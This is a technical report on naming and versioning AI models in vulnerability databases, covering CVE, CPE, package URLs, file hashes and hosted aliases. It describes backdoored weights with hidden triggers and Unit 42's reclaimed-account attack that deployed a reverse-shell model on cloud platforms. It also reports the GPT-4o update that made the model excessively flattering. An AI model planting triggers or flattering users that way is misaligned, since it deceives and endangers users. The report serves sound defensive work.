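NVIDIA makes one exception, for weights that someone has deliberately poisoned through the training data. The attacker adds examples that teach the model to misbehave when it sees a hidden trigger. The result is a specific weight file that users can identify and avoid, so NVIDIA accepts that it may deserve a CVE identifier. However, NVIDIA thinks checks on the origin of data and models often work better.

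The CVE Program's AI Working Group also thinks that most AI issues arise in applications of models and not in the models themselves, according to CVE Board minutes from October 2025. In January, the group was drafting a position on when AI flaws should receive identifiers (CVE Board, 2025). By October, it had a draft playbook covering prompt injection and bugs in the loading of model files. Board members were still discussing whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, and they wanted more precise guidance on what counts as a vulnerability. The draft isn't binding on CNAs, which have to follow the program's rules, and those rules don't exclude models.

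The argument for naming software is strong when a software update can remove the flaw. But if Harbor-7B's weights contain a hidden trigger, every framework will run the model correctly and no framework developer can supply a fix. The remedy is to stop using Harbor-7B, so users need its name. The same is true if the attacker edited the weights directly or hid the trigger in the architecture, two cases that NVIDIA's exception for poisoned training data doesn't mention.

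Users may also need a model's name after they have fixed the software. If a firm loaded dozens of downloaded models with an old release of NeMo, updating NeMo protects it from now on but doesn't reveal whether one of those models has already run an attacker's command. To find out, the firm needs a list of malicious files. Converting a model to a safe format doesn't always remove this kind of risk, though NVIDIA suggests that either doing so or switching frameworks will. Uni2TS and FlexTok worked only with safetensors, a format designed to be safe, and Unit 42 could still run code through the settings.

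In other cases, the model's name helps rule out a false alarm. NVD's *CVE-2026-27893* covers vLLM releases from 0.10.1 up to but not including 0.18.0, and the flaw is in two files that implement particular models. Someone who runs one of these releases with an unrelated model probably never uses either file. To check, they need to know which models the files support as well as their vLLM release.

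The hardest cases are flaws in a model's behaviour that its developer could fix. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) considers what would happen if machine learning algorithms received CVE identifiers. Under the CVE specification of the time, a flaw would get its own identifier only if someone could fix it separately from other flaws, and two versions of an algorithm would get separate identifiers only if their fixes were independent. A trick that works on every language model would probably fail this test. But if ExampleLab could retrain Base-7B to remove one weakness, users would have a corrected version to install and would need a record that named the old one. NVIDIA's argument therefore depends partly on how often developers can repair one model without solving the problem for all of them.

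### Databases that list models

*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli, 2024) proposed a separate database of AI vulnerabilities, supported by a bill of materials for each model. Several databases already list models but identify them in different ways.

AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, is a public collection of failures in AI systems. According to AVID's *auxiliary classes*, a guide to its data format, an entry identifies the affected system's developer and deployer, and one or more artifacts, each with a name and a type. An AVID report from February 2026 names Moonshot AI as the developer, Together AI as the deployer and Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 as the model. A testing tool checked whether the model would produce control codes that can disrupt other programs, and the model passed 52 of 58 attempts.

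The deployer field is useful because the same model can behave differently on different services. One host may run a quantized copy, and another may put a filter in front of the model. A CVE record has no equivalent field. However, AVID's artifact list has only a name and a type, so any version information has to go in the name, like the "0905" in this example.

AVID's names also vary in precision. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an older report that refers to `distilbert/distilbert-base-uncased-finetuned-sst-2-english`, the full name of a Hugging Face repository. In AVID's *Database*, the titles of dozens of reports from 2026 begin with "Multiple Model", so someone scanning the list learns very little about which models are affected. The first 58 reports of that year are copies of CVE records, most of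 which name software.

An AVID report is evidence that a system failed in a particular test, but it does not establish which versions have a flaw. AVID also has entries for recurring failures, which it calls vulnerabilities, but it has stopped adding them until the field agrees on what an AI vulnerability is. The reports on Kimi-K2, for example, show how the model performed on one service in February 2026, but not whether a later release fixed the problem.

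Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI applications, has a database based on research papers. Its `affectedModels` field contains display names such as "Llama 3.1 8B" and "Mistral 7B v0.3". These names are easy to recognise but don't identify a particular repository or file. The `cveId` field holds values like "cba592a9", which are not CVE identifiers, so a program could misinterpret them.

Insights DB, from the security company Protect AI, lists models by repository name. This removes the ambiguity of a display name, because an account can have only one repository with a given name. But if someone uploads the same files to another account, the copy has a different name, so a search for the original name won't find it.

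Sonatype's entries are the most exact. Sonatype (2026) lists two models in an entry for potentially unwanted applications. For each, the ecosystem is `hf-model`, the package is the path to a file in a repository, such as `ykilcher/totally-harmless-model/pytorch_model`, and the version is a 40-character commit hash. Sonatype (2025) identifies another model, `fake_model_run_calc`, in the same way. The names suggest that people made these models to demonstrate an attack.

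The table shows how each database might list Base-7B.

| Database | Likely entry for Base-7B |
|---|---|
| AVID | Developer: ExampleLab; type: Model; name: Base-7B |
| Promptfoo | Base 7B |
| Insights DB | ExampleLab/Base-7B |
| Sonatype | Ecosystem: hf-model; package: ExampleLab/Base-7B/pytorch_model; version: a commit hash |

Only the Sonatype format, as shown here, would distinguish files downloaded in March from files downloaded in June. That precision can also cause missed matches, because a commit hash changes whenever the publisher edits anything in the repository, even the documentation. If ExampleLab corrects a spelling mistake in its description of Base-7B, the repository gets a new hash even though the weights stay the same. An exact search for the new hash won't find the entry until Sonatype adds that hash.

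Copies of a model need to be listed separately too. Sonatype's 2026 entry has separate lines for two models that are both called `totally-harmless-model` but belong to different accounts and have different hashes. This approach works only for copies that somebody has already found.

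## Naming a model with CPE, package URLs and content hashes

A scanner can match a record to a model only if the record and the user's inventory both contain identifiers it can compare. A CPE name is an entry in a central dictionary of products. A package URL shows where someone published the model. A content hash is a number computed from the model's files. The three differ in who chooses the identifier and what makes it change.

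### CPE names and the central dictionary

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs NVD, also maintains Common Platform Enumeration (CPE). The current version, CPE 2.3, describes a product with eleven attributes. A name for release 1.4.1 of Base-7B might be:

```
cpe:2.3:a:examplelab:base-7b:1.4.1:*:*:*:*:*:*:*
```

| Attribute | What it holds | Value for Base-7B |
|---|---|---|
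| `part` | `a` for an application, `o` for an operating system, `h` for hardware | a |
| `vendor` | The supplier | examplelab |
| `product` | The product | base-7b |
| `version` | The release | 1.4.1 |
| `update` | A patch level or pre-release label | * |
| `edition` | An older edition field, kept for compatibility | * |
| `language` | The language of the user interface | * |
| `sw_edition` | The edition for a particular market, such as "professional" | * |
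| `target_sw` | The software environment the product runs in | * |
| `target_hw` | The processor type | * |
| `other` | Anything else | * |

An asterisk means "any value". The attributes suit desktop software better than models. A model is not an application, an operating system or hardware, so it goes under `a` (application) as the closest fit. No attribute is meant for numerical precision, file format or base model, so the hobbyist's 4-bit copy of NotesBot could have "4bit" in the product name, `sw_edition` or `other`.

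To match two names, a tool checks whether each attribute value in the first name equals or includes the corresponding value in the second. In an example from MITRE's *Common Platform Enumeration*, a name for Internet Explorer with version `8.*` and any language matches an installed copy with version 8.0.6001 in American English. The match fails if the vendor is written differently in the two names, such as `examplelab` in one and `example_lab` in the other.

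CPE names identify classes of products, not individual installations, according to NIST's *Common Platform Enumeration 2.3 (CPE 2.3)*. A name can stand for Base-7B 1.4.1 or for every release of Base-7B, but not for the copy on one hospital's server. If somebody tampers with that copy, its CPE name stays the same.

The main practical problem is that users can't work out a CPE name from what they know about a product. Whoever created the entry chose the spelling, and everyone else has to look it up. For example, the CVE record for llama.cpp gives the vendor as `ggml-org` in its product fields, but the CVE Program's copy of the record also contains a CPE name with the vendor `ggml`. A tool that built the CPE name from the project's GitHub account would use `ggml-org` and find nothing.

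An April 2026 draft by GCVE describes the underlying weakness that the name often serves as the identifier, so renaming a product can break every reference to it. GCVE proposes to give each vendor and product a permanent number and to use relations such as "renamed-to" and "synonym-of" to link numbers that belong together. But a program computes the numbers from the names, so in the draft's example, "misp", "misp-project" and "MISP Project" get three different numbers, and a person still has to notice that they refer to the same vendor.

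CPE can name a model, as NVD's DeepSeek entries show, but those entries put the model's generation in the product name. This makes `deepseek-v2` and `deepseek-v3` separate products, so a single version range cannot cover both. CPE entries for AI software are easier to find than entries for models. For example, GCVE's CPE catalogue lists `cpe:2.3:a:vercel:ai`, a toolkit for building AI applications despite its general name. The catalogue links the entry to the toolkit's GitHub repository, but JavaScript developers normally install the toolkit from the npm registry. A scanner that finds the npm package therefore needs another link to match it to the CPE entry.

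The dictionary also lags behind the market. VulDB's *Common Platform Enumeration* calls it "very slowly updated", and VulDB, which runs a commercial vulnerability database, keeps its own extended dictionary with more products and versions. This fills gaps for VulDB's customers, but names found only there won't match anything in NVD.

### NIST's cut in enrichment

The NVD used to try to add CPE names and other details to every CVE record, a process called enrichment. NIST ended that policy on 15 April 2026 (NIST, 2026). CVE submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and were nearly a third higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. NIST enriched almost 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, but still fell behind.

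Security Magazine lists three groups of records that NIST now prioritizes: flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA knows attackers have exploited, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in "critical software" as a 2021 executive order defines it. Other records still appear in NVD, labeled "Lowest Priority - not scheduled for immediate enrichment". NIST also moved its backlog of records from before 1 March 2026 into this unscheduled group. Users can email NIST to ask it to enrich a particular record, which it will do as resources allow.

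The criteria don't mention AI. A widely used program for serving models, such as vLLM, could qualify because a federal agency runs it. A research library like FlexTok, or a model like Harbor-7B from an anonymous account, probably wouldn't qualify unless attackers were known to be exploiting it. Tools that search only by CPE name will raise no alert for software or models that don't qualify, as Security Magazine warns.

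NIST also no longer re-analyses records that change after enrichment unless it learns of a change that materially affects its own data. For example, NVD's affected range for Base-7B might end at 1.4.1 when ExampleLab discovers that release 2.0.0 brought the flaw back. The CNA can correct the CVE record the same day, but NVD's range may stay wrong until somebody alerts NIST.

NVD has partly made up for the cut by showing the product data that CNAs supply. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), an IT firm, dates this change to 17 June and estimates it affects about 95% of existing NVD records. BaseFortify's *Make Sense of It All* (2026) describes how a monitoring service can use the data. CVE-2026-12576 has no CPE configuration, but its product fields list Delta DVP80ES3 versions up to 1.06.00 as affected. If a customer's inventory lists version 1.05.00 of that product, BaseFortify can send a warning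 without waiting for NIST.

This works when the CNA has filled in the fields well. NVD corrected the unusable version field in the NeMo record during enrichment, but it may never correct a similar record today if that record falls outside the three priority groups.

NIST hopes to restore some of the lost coverage with AI. NIST's *Shaping the NVD for the Future* announces V-etalon, a tool for enriching records, and NIST's *ITL AI Webinar* (2026) advertises a September session on an agent that does similar work. Such tools could produce CPE names faster, but they don't change what a CPE name can express. A new version of the scheme might, but NIST's *Common Platform Enumeration 3.0 (CPE 3.0)* (2026) reported that no specification text existed as of June, and the only focus it named was hardware. In August, NIST asked the public whether current product naming schemes are sufficient for an "AI-driven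 environment", according to ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026). That question could include how to name models, but it could equally be about the large number of flaws that AI tools discover.

### Package URLs

A package URL, or purl, needs no dictionary. Users can build one from information they already have, as a post on Energy Central, a power industry site, points out in arguing for purls in CVE records. For example, someone who downloaded ExampleLab/Base-7B from Hugging Face can build its purl from the site, account and repository names. Ecma International standardized the format in *ECMA-427* (2025).

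Ecma International's *Package-URL specification* divides a purl into seven components:

```
scheme:type/namespace/name@version?qualifiers#subpath
```

The scheme of a package URL is always `pkg`. The type gives the registry or kind of package, and the namespace is usually an account or organisation. Qualifiers hold extra details as key-value pairs, and the subpath points to something inside the package. Only the scheme, type and name are required.

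Each type has its own rules, which Package-URL's *PURL TYPES* sets out. For the `huggingface` type, the namespace is the account, the name is the repository, and the version is the hash of a commit. A revision of Base-7B could be:

```
pkg:huggingface/ExampleLab/Base-7B@27fa904c
```

(A real hash has 40 characters. This section shortens the invented ones to eight.)

Small spelling differences also matter in purls, but there are rules for resolving them. Account and repository names are case-sensitive in Hugging Face purls and must be lower case in GitHub purls. The 2026 MoviePilot record breaks the GitHub rule by using two capitals in `pkg:github/jxxghp/MoviePilot`. A tool that converts this purl and the one it is searching for to the standard form will match them, but a tool that compares the raw text may not.

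Some products don't use purls for models. JFrog's *XRAY*, the documentation for a commercial scanner, identifies a Hugging Face model as `huggingfaceml://bert`, but spells the prefix `huggingface.ml://` in the neighbouring column. Someone has to translate such identifiers before comparing them with the purl in a CVE record.

**Models in private registries.** Companies often keep their models in MLflow, a tool for tracking machine learning work, which has its own purl type. The version is the number that MLflow assigned, so version 3 comes after version 2. The name and number identify a model only on one server, so the purl must include that server's address. If a hospital registers its download of Base-7B as "clinical-model", version 1, nothing in the purl identifies ExampleLab. The CNA can't list this purl in a public record because it has no way of knowing that the purl exists. The hospital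 may not want to publish the purl either. Package-URL's example for Microsoft's Azure cloud includes the customer's subscription number and workspace name.

**Models in container registries.** Some companies store models in registries built for container images, which follow the OCI standard. The version in an `oci` purl is a SHA-256 digest, a hash of the stored object. The registry's address is optional, and Package-URL does not treat it as the only location, so a copy in another registry can keep the same name and digest. The purl has no namespace, so only the digest distinguishes two unrelated models called `base-7b`.

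Even the digest can be written in two ways. Package-URL's examples encode the colon after "sha256" as `%3A`, but the Ecma specification prohibits encoding colons. A tool should therefore decode purls before comparing them.

The `generic` type can identify a weight file on an ordinary website, with a download address and a checksum as optional qualifiers. Package-URL advises against using it where a more specific type exists.

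### Why commit hashes can't form a range

The Ecma specification calls a version a "plain and opaque string", so a purl can identify a version but doesn't show whether it came before or after another. This matters little for a package with numbered releases, because the registry's own rules supply the order. For a Hugging Face model, the version string is a commit hash, and the order of two versions can't be determined from their hashes alone.

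Git computes a commit's hash from the files, the author, the time, the message and the hash of the previous commit. Changing one letter of this input produces an unrelated hash. Suppose the March revision of Base-7B has the hash `e83b51d0` and the June revision has `27fa904c`. The June hash comes first when the two are sorted numerically or alphabetically, so "everything before `27fa904c`" would leave out the March revision, even though it is older.

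A `git` range in a CVE record avoids this problem by relying on the repository's history. Otherwise, the CNA must list every affected hash. If ExampleLab made 30 commits between introducing the flaw and fixing it, the list has 30 entries. Each new commit adds another until the flaw is fixed.

A user can also leave out the version and write only `pkg:huggingface/ExampleLab/Base-7B`. This covers every revision of the repository, including corrected ones. A scanner can still find the record, but it can't determine whether the user's copy has the flaw.

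### Several files in one repository

A commit hash identifies the contents of a whole repository, which may include several copies of the same model, all sharing one purl. Microsoft's deberta-v3-base, for example, comes in more than one file format, and repositories of quantized copies often hold 4-bit, 5-bit and 8-bit files.

A vulnerability record needs to identify the specific file when the flaw is in the file and not in the model. Suppose ExampleLab publishes Base-7B as a pickle file, `pytorch_model.bin`, and a safetensors file, `model.safetensors`, and an attacker has hidden code in the pickle file. A record that gives only the repository and commit also flags everyone who uses the safetensors file.

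Package-URL defines no qualifier for the format of a Hugging Face model. One proposal would add one, with values such as `distro=pytorch`. The general grammar already offers a partial solution, because a subpath can point to a single file:

```
pkg:huggingface/ExampleLab/Base-7B@27fa904c#pytorch_model.bin
```

Naming the affected file in the subpath helps only if the user's inventory also records which file the program loaded. Many loading libraries choose the file themselves, so users may not know which one was loaded. A CVE record also has a separate field for affected files, and a CNA might use that field instead of the subpath, or use neither.

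### Hashes of the files themselves

A content hash is computed only from the bytes of a file. SHA-256, the most common kind, turns a file of any size into a number of 64 hexadecimal digits. In practice, two different files never have the same hash. If the hash of a downloaded weight file matches the hash in a vulnerability record, the user has the exact file listed in the record, whatever its name or source.

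Hugging Face repositories already contain these hashes. Git handles very large files badly, so the repository stores a short text file, called a pointer, in place of the weights. The pointer contains the SHA-256 hash and size of the weights file. The commit hash covers the pointer, so it also identifies the exact weights.

SWHID and OmniBOR build on the same idea. Software Heritage, an archive of source code, developed the Software Hash Identifier (SWHID), which can identify a file, a directory, a commit, a release or the state of a repository. For a Git commit, it reuses Git's own hash, so the June revision of Base-7B becomes `swh:1:rev:27fa904c`. Unlike a purl, this identifier contains no account name and stays valid if the repository moves.

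OmniBOR is designed to record how software was made. It gives each file an identifier and has the build tool list the identifiers of everything that went into the result. If the medical software firm's training program supported OmniBOR, the list for NotesBot-7B would include the weight files of Base-7B. The scheme depends on that support, since nobody can reconstruct the list from the finished weights.

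The three schemes produce different numbers for the same file, because OmniBOR and SWHID follow Git in adding a short header before they compute the hash, and SWHID uses the older SHA-1 algorithm. An empty file shows the difference:

| Scheme | Identifier of an empty file, shortened |
|---|---|
| SHA-256 | `e3b0c442` |
| OmniBOR | `gitoid:blob:sha256:473a0f4c` |
| SWHID | `swh:1:cnt:e69de29b` |

Nobody can convert one of these identifiers into another without the file. Two programs can also compute different SWHIDs for what looks like the same file, because a program that reads the model's Git repository hashes the pointer, while one that reads the downloaded folder hashes the weights.

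### Same model, different hash

The precision of a content hash is also its main weakness. Saving a model again can change the file without changing a single weight. A safetensors file shows why. It starts with the length of a header, then has the header itself, which describes the weights, and ends with the weights as raw numbers. Take a toy model with two weights, stored in a block called `w`. Its header could be:

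```json
{"w":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2],"data_offsets":[0,8]}}
```

The header says that `w` contains two 32-bit numbers, which take up the first eight bytes of the data. Now suppose somebody opens the model and saves it with a comment:

```json
{"__metadata__":{"note":"saved again"},
 "w":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2],"data_offsets":[0,8]}}
```

Both files contain the same eight bytes of weights, and a program that loads either one gets the same model. But the headers differ, so the files have unrelated SHA-256 hashes.

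Identical weights can also have different hashes for reasons other than comments. PyTorch's usual format is a zip archive with an internal folder named after the file, so saving the same weights as `a.pt` and `b.pt` gives two different hashes. Hugging Face's software splits large models into several files, and changing the size limit changes where the splits fall. Converting a model from pickle to safetensors rewrites the whole file, even if every weight stays the same.

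A list of hashes therefore produces almost no false matches but may miss many real ones. If a record gives the hash of Base-7B's weight file, a tool can use it to find exact copies under any name, including those that other accounts have uploaded. It won't find a copy that somebody re-saved, nor will it find NotesBot-7B or its quantized copy, whose weights are different. The tool also can't tell from two different hashes whether the files are nearly the same or have nothing in common.

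One remedy is to hash the weights and ignore the packaging. A tool could load each block of weights, sort the blocks by name, and hash their names, shapes and values. Both toy files would then get the same hash, as would a pickle file and its safetensors conversion if the names and precision stayed the same. Quantizing or fine-tuning would still change the hash. SHA-256 file hashes, OmniBOR and SWHID don't do this because they all work on the raw bytes.

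Whether a hash of the weights or of the whole file is better depends on where the flaw is. If training left a hidden trigger in Base-7B's weights, every re-saved copy has the trigger too, and a hash of the weights would match them all. If the flaw is malicious code in a pickle file, a hash of the weights would also match the safetensors conversion, which has identical weights but is harmless, so the ordinary file hash is the right choice. Neither hash helps with a flaw in the tokenizer, which is in a separate file with its own hash.

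### Names that change owner

Purls and CPE names work only if a supplier's name keeps belonging to the same supplier. Unit 42 showed that this isn't guaranteed on Hugging Face, where anyone can register the name of a deleted account. The new owner can then create a repository with the same name as one of the old models, and every program that fetches the model by name will download the new owner's files.

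Whether users notice that an attacker has taken over an old account name depends on what happened to the original model. If the owner deleted the model along with the account, requests for it return an error until the attacker registers the name, so users have some chance of noticing. If the owner transferred the model to another account before deleting the old one, Hugging Face redirects requests to the new location until the attacker registers the old name. The same requests then return the attacker's model, and users see no interruption.

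Unit 42 tested this on two cloud platforms that offer models from Hugging Face. Google's Vertex AI still listed several models as verified for deployment although their authors' accounts no longer existed. The researchers registered one of those account names and uploaded a model containing a reverse shell, which gives an outsider a command line on the machine that runs it. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained access to its container, which had limited reach within Google's cloud. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where they obtained the permissions of the machine that served the model. They removed the malicious code after each demonstration.

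Unit 42 also found thousands of open-source projects on GitHub that referred to models whose names anyone could claim, and several such models on Kaggle, Google's data science site. Since Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, Google has scanned daily for models whose authors have disappeared and blocked their deployment on Vertex AI. Unit 42 says the risk remains for anyone who fetches models by name alone.

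The same weakness affects vulnerability records. Suppose ExampleLab moves Base-7B to a new account and deletes the old one, and an attacker then takes over the name ExampleLab and uploads a malicious Base-7B. A CNA publishes a record about the malicious model, identifying it as `pkg:huggingface/ExampleLab/Base-7B` without listing revisions. A hospital that downloaded the genuine model a year ago has the same purl in its inventory, so it gets a false match. If the CNA later publishes a record about a flaw in the genuine model under its new account name, the hospital's old purl won't match, and the hospital will miss the flaw.

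A routine reorganisation can also leave one model with two package URLs (purls). Package-URL's example `pkg:huggingface/distilbert-base-uncased` has no account name because Hugging Face once kept some well-known models outside any account. The model now belongs to the `distilbert` account. The old and new purls lead to the same repository, but a tool that compares them as text will treat them as two products.

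Adding a commit hash solves most of the problem. Unit 42 advises developers to request a specific commit when they load a model. An attacker who takes over a name can't make different files produce the old hash, so the request fails instead of returning the wrong model. A commit hash in a vulnerability record also distinguishes the genuine Base-7B from the impostor. Unit 42 also recommends that users keep a checked copy of important models in storage they control. With that copy, somebody can still compute the hashes after the original repository is gone.

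### Base-7B in each scheme

These are possible identifiers for Base-7B, with invented hashes. The MLflow example assumes that a hospital has registered the model on its own server.

| Scheme | Identifier |
|---|---|
| CPE | `cpe:2.3:a:examplelab:base-7b:1.4.1:*:*:*:*:*:*:*` |
| purl, Hugging Face | `pkg:huggingface/ExampleLab/Base-7B@27fa904c` |
| purl, MLflow | `pkg:mlflow/clinical-model@1?repository_url=<server>` |
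| purl, OCI | `pkg:oci/base-7b@sha256:91d4e6a0` |
| purl, generic | `pkg:generic/base-7b?checksum=sha256:b52c07fe` |
| SHA-256 of the weight file | `b52c07fe` |
| OmniBOR, weight file | `gitoid:blob:sha256:6ad90e13` |
| SWHID, weight file | `swh:1:cnt:c07e45b9` |
| SWHID, commit | `swh:1:rev:27fa904c` |

The next table shows what a tool can distinguish with each of them.

| Scheme | Supplier | Revision | File | Format | Hosted endpoint |
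|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPE | Yes, under the dictionary's spelling | Only if the supplier numbers its releases | No | No | Only as a separate product |
| purl, Hugging Face | Yes, by account name | Yes | With a subpath | Only through the file name | No |
| purl, MLflow | No | Yes, on one server | With a subpath | No | No |
| purl, OCI | Only through an optional address | Yes | With a subpath | Only if each format is stored separately | No |
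| File hash (SHA-256, OmniBOR or SWHID) | No | Only if that file changed | Yes | Yes, though the hash doesn't reveal which format it is | No |
| SWHID, commit | No | Yes | No | No | No |

A CNA can combine several of these identifiers in one record. For Base-7B, it could put the purl in the `packageURL` field, list the affected commits as versions, and add a CPE name for tools that search by CPE. A product entry has no field for a file hash, so the CNA would have to list the hash as if it were a version or put it in the description. Few scanners are likely to look for it in either place.

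The last column is nearly empty because a customer of base-latest has no files to hash and no repository to point to. ExampleLab could get a CPE name for the service, or somebody could write `pkg:generic/base-latest`, but either identifier would only repeat the alias, which stays the same when ExampleLab replaces the model behind it.

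## Hosted models that change behind a fixed name

Customers of base-latest can usually identify the model only by the name in their requests, and ExampleLab can change nearly everything behind that name.

### What can change

A hosted model depends on several parts, and a flaw can enter or leave the service through any of them.

- The weights. By May 2025 OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in its chatbot ChatGPT, all under the name GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).
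- The system prompt, a set of instructions that the provider adds to each conversation. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, mention three incidents in 2025 in which users of xAI's model Grok on the social network X got a modified system prompt.
- The filters that block dangerous requests or answers. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same capabilities, but only Fable 5 has safety classifiers, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic gave these two configurations separate names, which a provider doesn't have to do.
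- The numerical precision. A provider can cut costs by serving a quantized copy of the same model.
- The serving software. OpenAI's *Changelog* has an entry from September 2026 about a bug that degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI fixed it three days after releasing the models and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. The names stayed the same.
- The routing, which decides which server or model answers a request.

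### Aliases and snapshots in late 2026

Providers offer snapshots so that customers can avoid some of these changes. It's often impossible to tell from a name whether it refers to a snapshot or an alias.

Anthropic's model names are the clearest example of the problem. `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version, but `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself a snapshot. Anthropic stopped putting dates in snapshot names with the 4.6 generation, and its *Model IDs and versioning* calls it a common misconception that these undated names are later pointed at newer snapshots.

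OpenAI also uses undated names for both snapshots and aliases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists only one snapshot, `gpt-6-astra`, whereas `gpt-5.6` is an alias for `gpt-5.6-sol`.

| Name | Kind | What the provider says about it |
|---|---|---|
| `chat-latest` (OpenAI) | Alias | Points to a current ChatGPT model and changes regularly |
| `gpt-6-astra` (OpenAI) | Snapshot | Keeps performance and behaviour consistent |
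| `claude-sonnet-4-5` (Anthropic) | Alias | Points to the newest dated snapshot of version 4.5 |
| `claude-sonnet-4-6` (Anthropic) | Snapshot | Has fixed weights and configuration |
| `gemini-flash-latest` (Google) | Alias | Changes with each new release, after two weeks' notice by email |
| `gemini-3.5-flash` (Google) | Stable model | "Usually" doesn't change |

Some alias changes are easy to trace. When OpenAI moved `gpt-realtime-mini` to a new snapshot in January 2026, it published the dated names of both the new and the previous snapshot, and a CNA could put those names in a record. Google's `gemini-flash-latest` moved to `gemini-3.5-flash` on 19 May 2026, according to a copy of Google's release notes at Tech Dev Notes (2026). But OpenAI announced five releases or updates of `chat-latest` between May and October 2026 without giving a dated name for the model behind any of them, so an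 outsider can only record the date.

A stable name can also become an alias for another model when the provider retires the original. Google recommends stable names for most production applications, and `gemini-2.5-flash` was one. Since 1 December 2026, requests for it have gone to `gemini-3.5-flash-lite`, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. A customer who never changed the name now uses a different model. If a CNA publishes a record about `gemini-3.5-flash-lite`, that customer won't find it by searching for the old name.

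The same alias can refer to different model versions for different customers at the same time. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, an alias points to the version Anthropic recommends for the customer's provider, which may be Anthropic itself or a cloud company.

### What a snapshot doesn't freeze

A hosted model's behaviour can change even when its name refers to a fixed snapshot. Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models* (2025) stated that models with the same snapshot date were identical on all platforms and did not change. In its current documentation, Anthropic makes the narrower claim that the weights stay fixed, and says it may change the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, which picks each piece of text from the model's predictions. It tells customers who notice unexpected behaviour under an unchanged name that an infrastructure update is the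 most likely cause.

A snapshot name is therefore enough to identify the model affected by a flaw in the weights, such as a hidden trigger. If the flaw is in a filter or a server, the record also needs dates.

A vulnerability record may also need to include a location. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers Claude Fable 5 through two endpoints (addresses to which programs send requests). One accepts separate names for United States, Europe and worldwide routing. The weights may be the same everywhere, but a fault in one group of servers affects only the customers whose requests reach those servers.

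### Two documented episodes

OpenAI rolled out an update of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. It did not proactively announce the update because it expected the effect to be subtle, but the update made the model excessively flattering and too ready to endorse users' doubts, anger and impulses. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On 28 April, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

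Within a week, the name GPT-4o referred to the old model, the new model, and the new model with a different system prompt. During the rollout and the rollback, two users could have reached different versions at the same time. Someone who tested GPT-4o on 23 April and again on 30 April would have missed the flattery. A CNA might not regard flattery as a vulnerability, but a security flaw could appear and disappear in the same way.

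Anthropic's case is closer to an ordinary software fault. In August and September 2025, three bugs in its serving systems made some of Claude's answers worse. The table is based on Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

| Fault | Models | Dates | Platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The router sent some requests to servers meant for very long inputs | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; fix deployed from 4 September | Anthropic's own service, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI |
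| A misconfiguration produced stray characters and errors in code | Opus 4 and 4.1; Sonnet 4 | 25–28 August; 25 August–2 September | Anthropic's own service |
| A compiler bug interfered with the choice of the next word | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | From 25 August; rolled back for Haiku on 4 September and for Opus on 12 September | Anthropic's own service |

A record that listed only "Claude Sonnet 4" would have been of little use to a customer. The routing fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. On Bedrock the peak was 0.18%, and on Vertex AI the share stayed below 0.0004%. The fault was also spread less evenly than these averages suggest, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too.

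Anthropic's first public account used dates much as a CVE record uses version numbers. The company's status page, quoted in Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025), listed one bug in Sonnet 4 "from Aug 5-Sep 4" as resolved. The later postmortem shows that this end date was too early for some customers. The fix reached all of Anthropic's own platforms and Vertex AI only by 16 September, and its rollout to Bedrock was still incomplete when Anthropic published the postmortem. Anthropic also added Opus 3 to the second issue on 12 September, according to its *Model output quality* (2025). Any record of a flaw in a hosted model will probably need similar corrections to its dates and list of affected models.

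Anthropic had more information than any outsider and still took weeks to find the causes. Its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and the symptoms differed between platforms.

### Testing whether two sets of answers come from the same model

An outsider can't inspect the servers, but can collect answers at two different times and check whether they differ more than chance would explain. Even an unchanged model will answer the same question in different ways, because language models normally choose each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a set of likely ones.

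Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample test. One sample of answers comes from a reference P, which could be published weights or the same service at an earlier date. The other comes from the service under test, Q. The test estimates a distance between them, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

```
MMD(P, Q) = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2 · E[k(p, q)]
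```

Here p and p′ are two answers from P, q and q′ are two answers from Q, E is the average, and k measures how similar two answers to the same prompt are. Gao and colleagues got the best results with a k that counts the positions where both answers have the same token. The distance is large when answers resemble others from their own sample more than they resemble those from the other sample.

Suppose base-latest answers a prompt twice in March with "The ship sank" and "The ship sailed", and twice in June with "A boat sank" and "A boat sailed". If each word is one token, the two March answers agree in two positions, and so do the two June answers. The four pairings of a March answer with a June answer agree in 1, 0, 0 and 1 positions, an average of 0.5. The estimated distance is 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3.

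To find out whether a distance of 3 is unusually large, the tester can shuffle the March and June labels many times and recompute the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance of 3 or more, the tester concludes that the model changed. Four answers are far too few for this test because there are hardly any ways to shuffle them.

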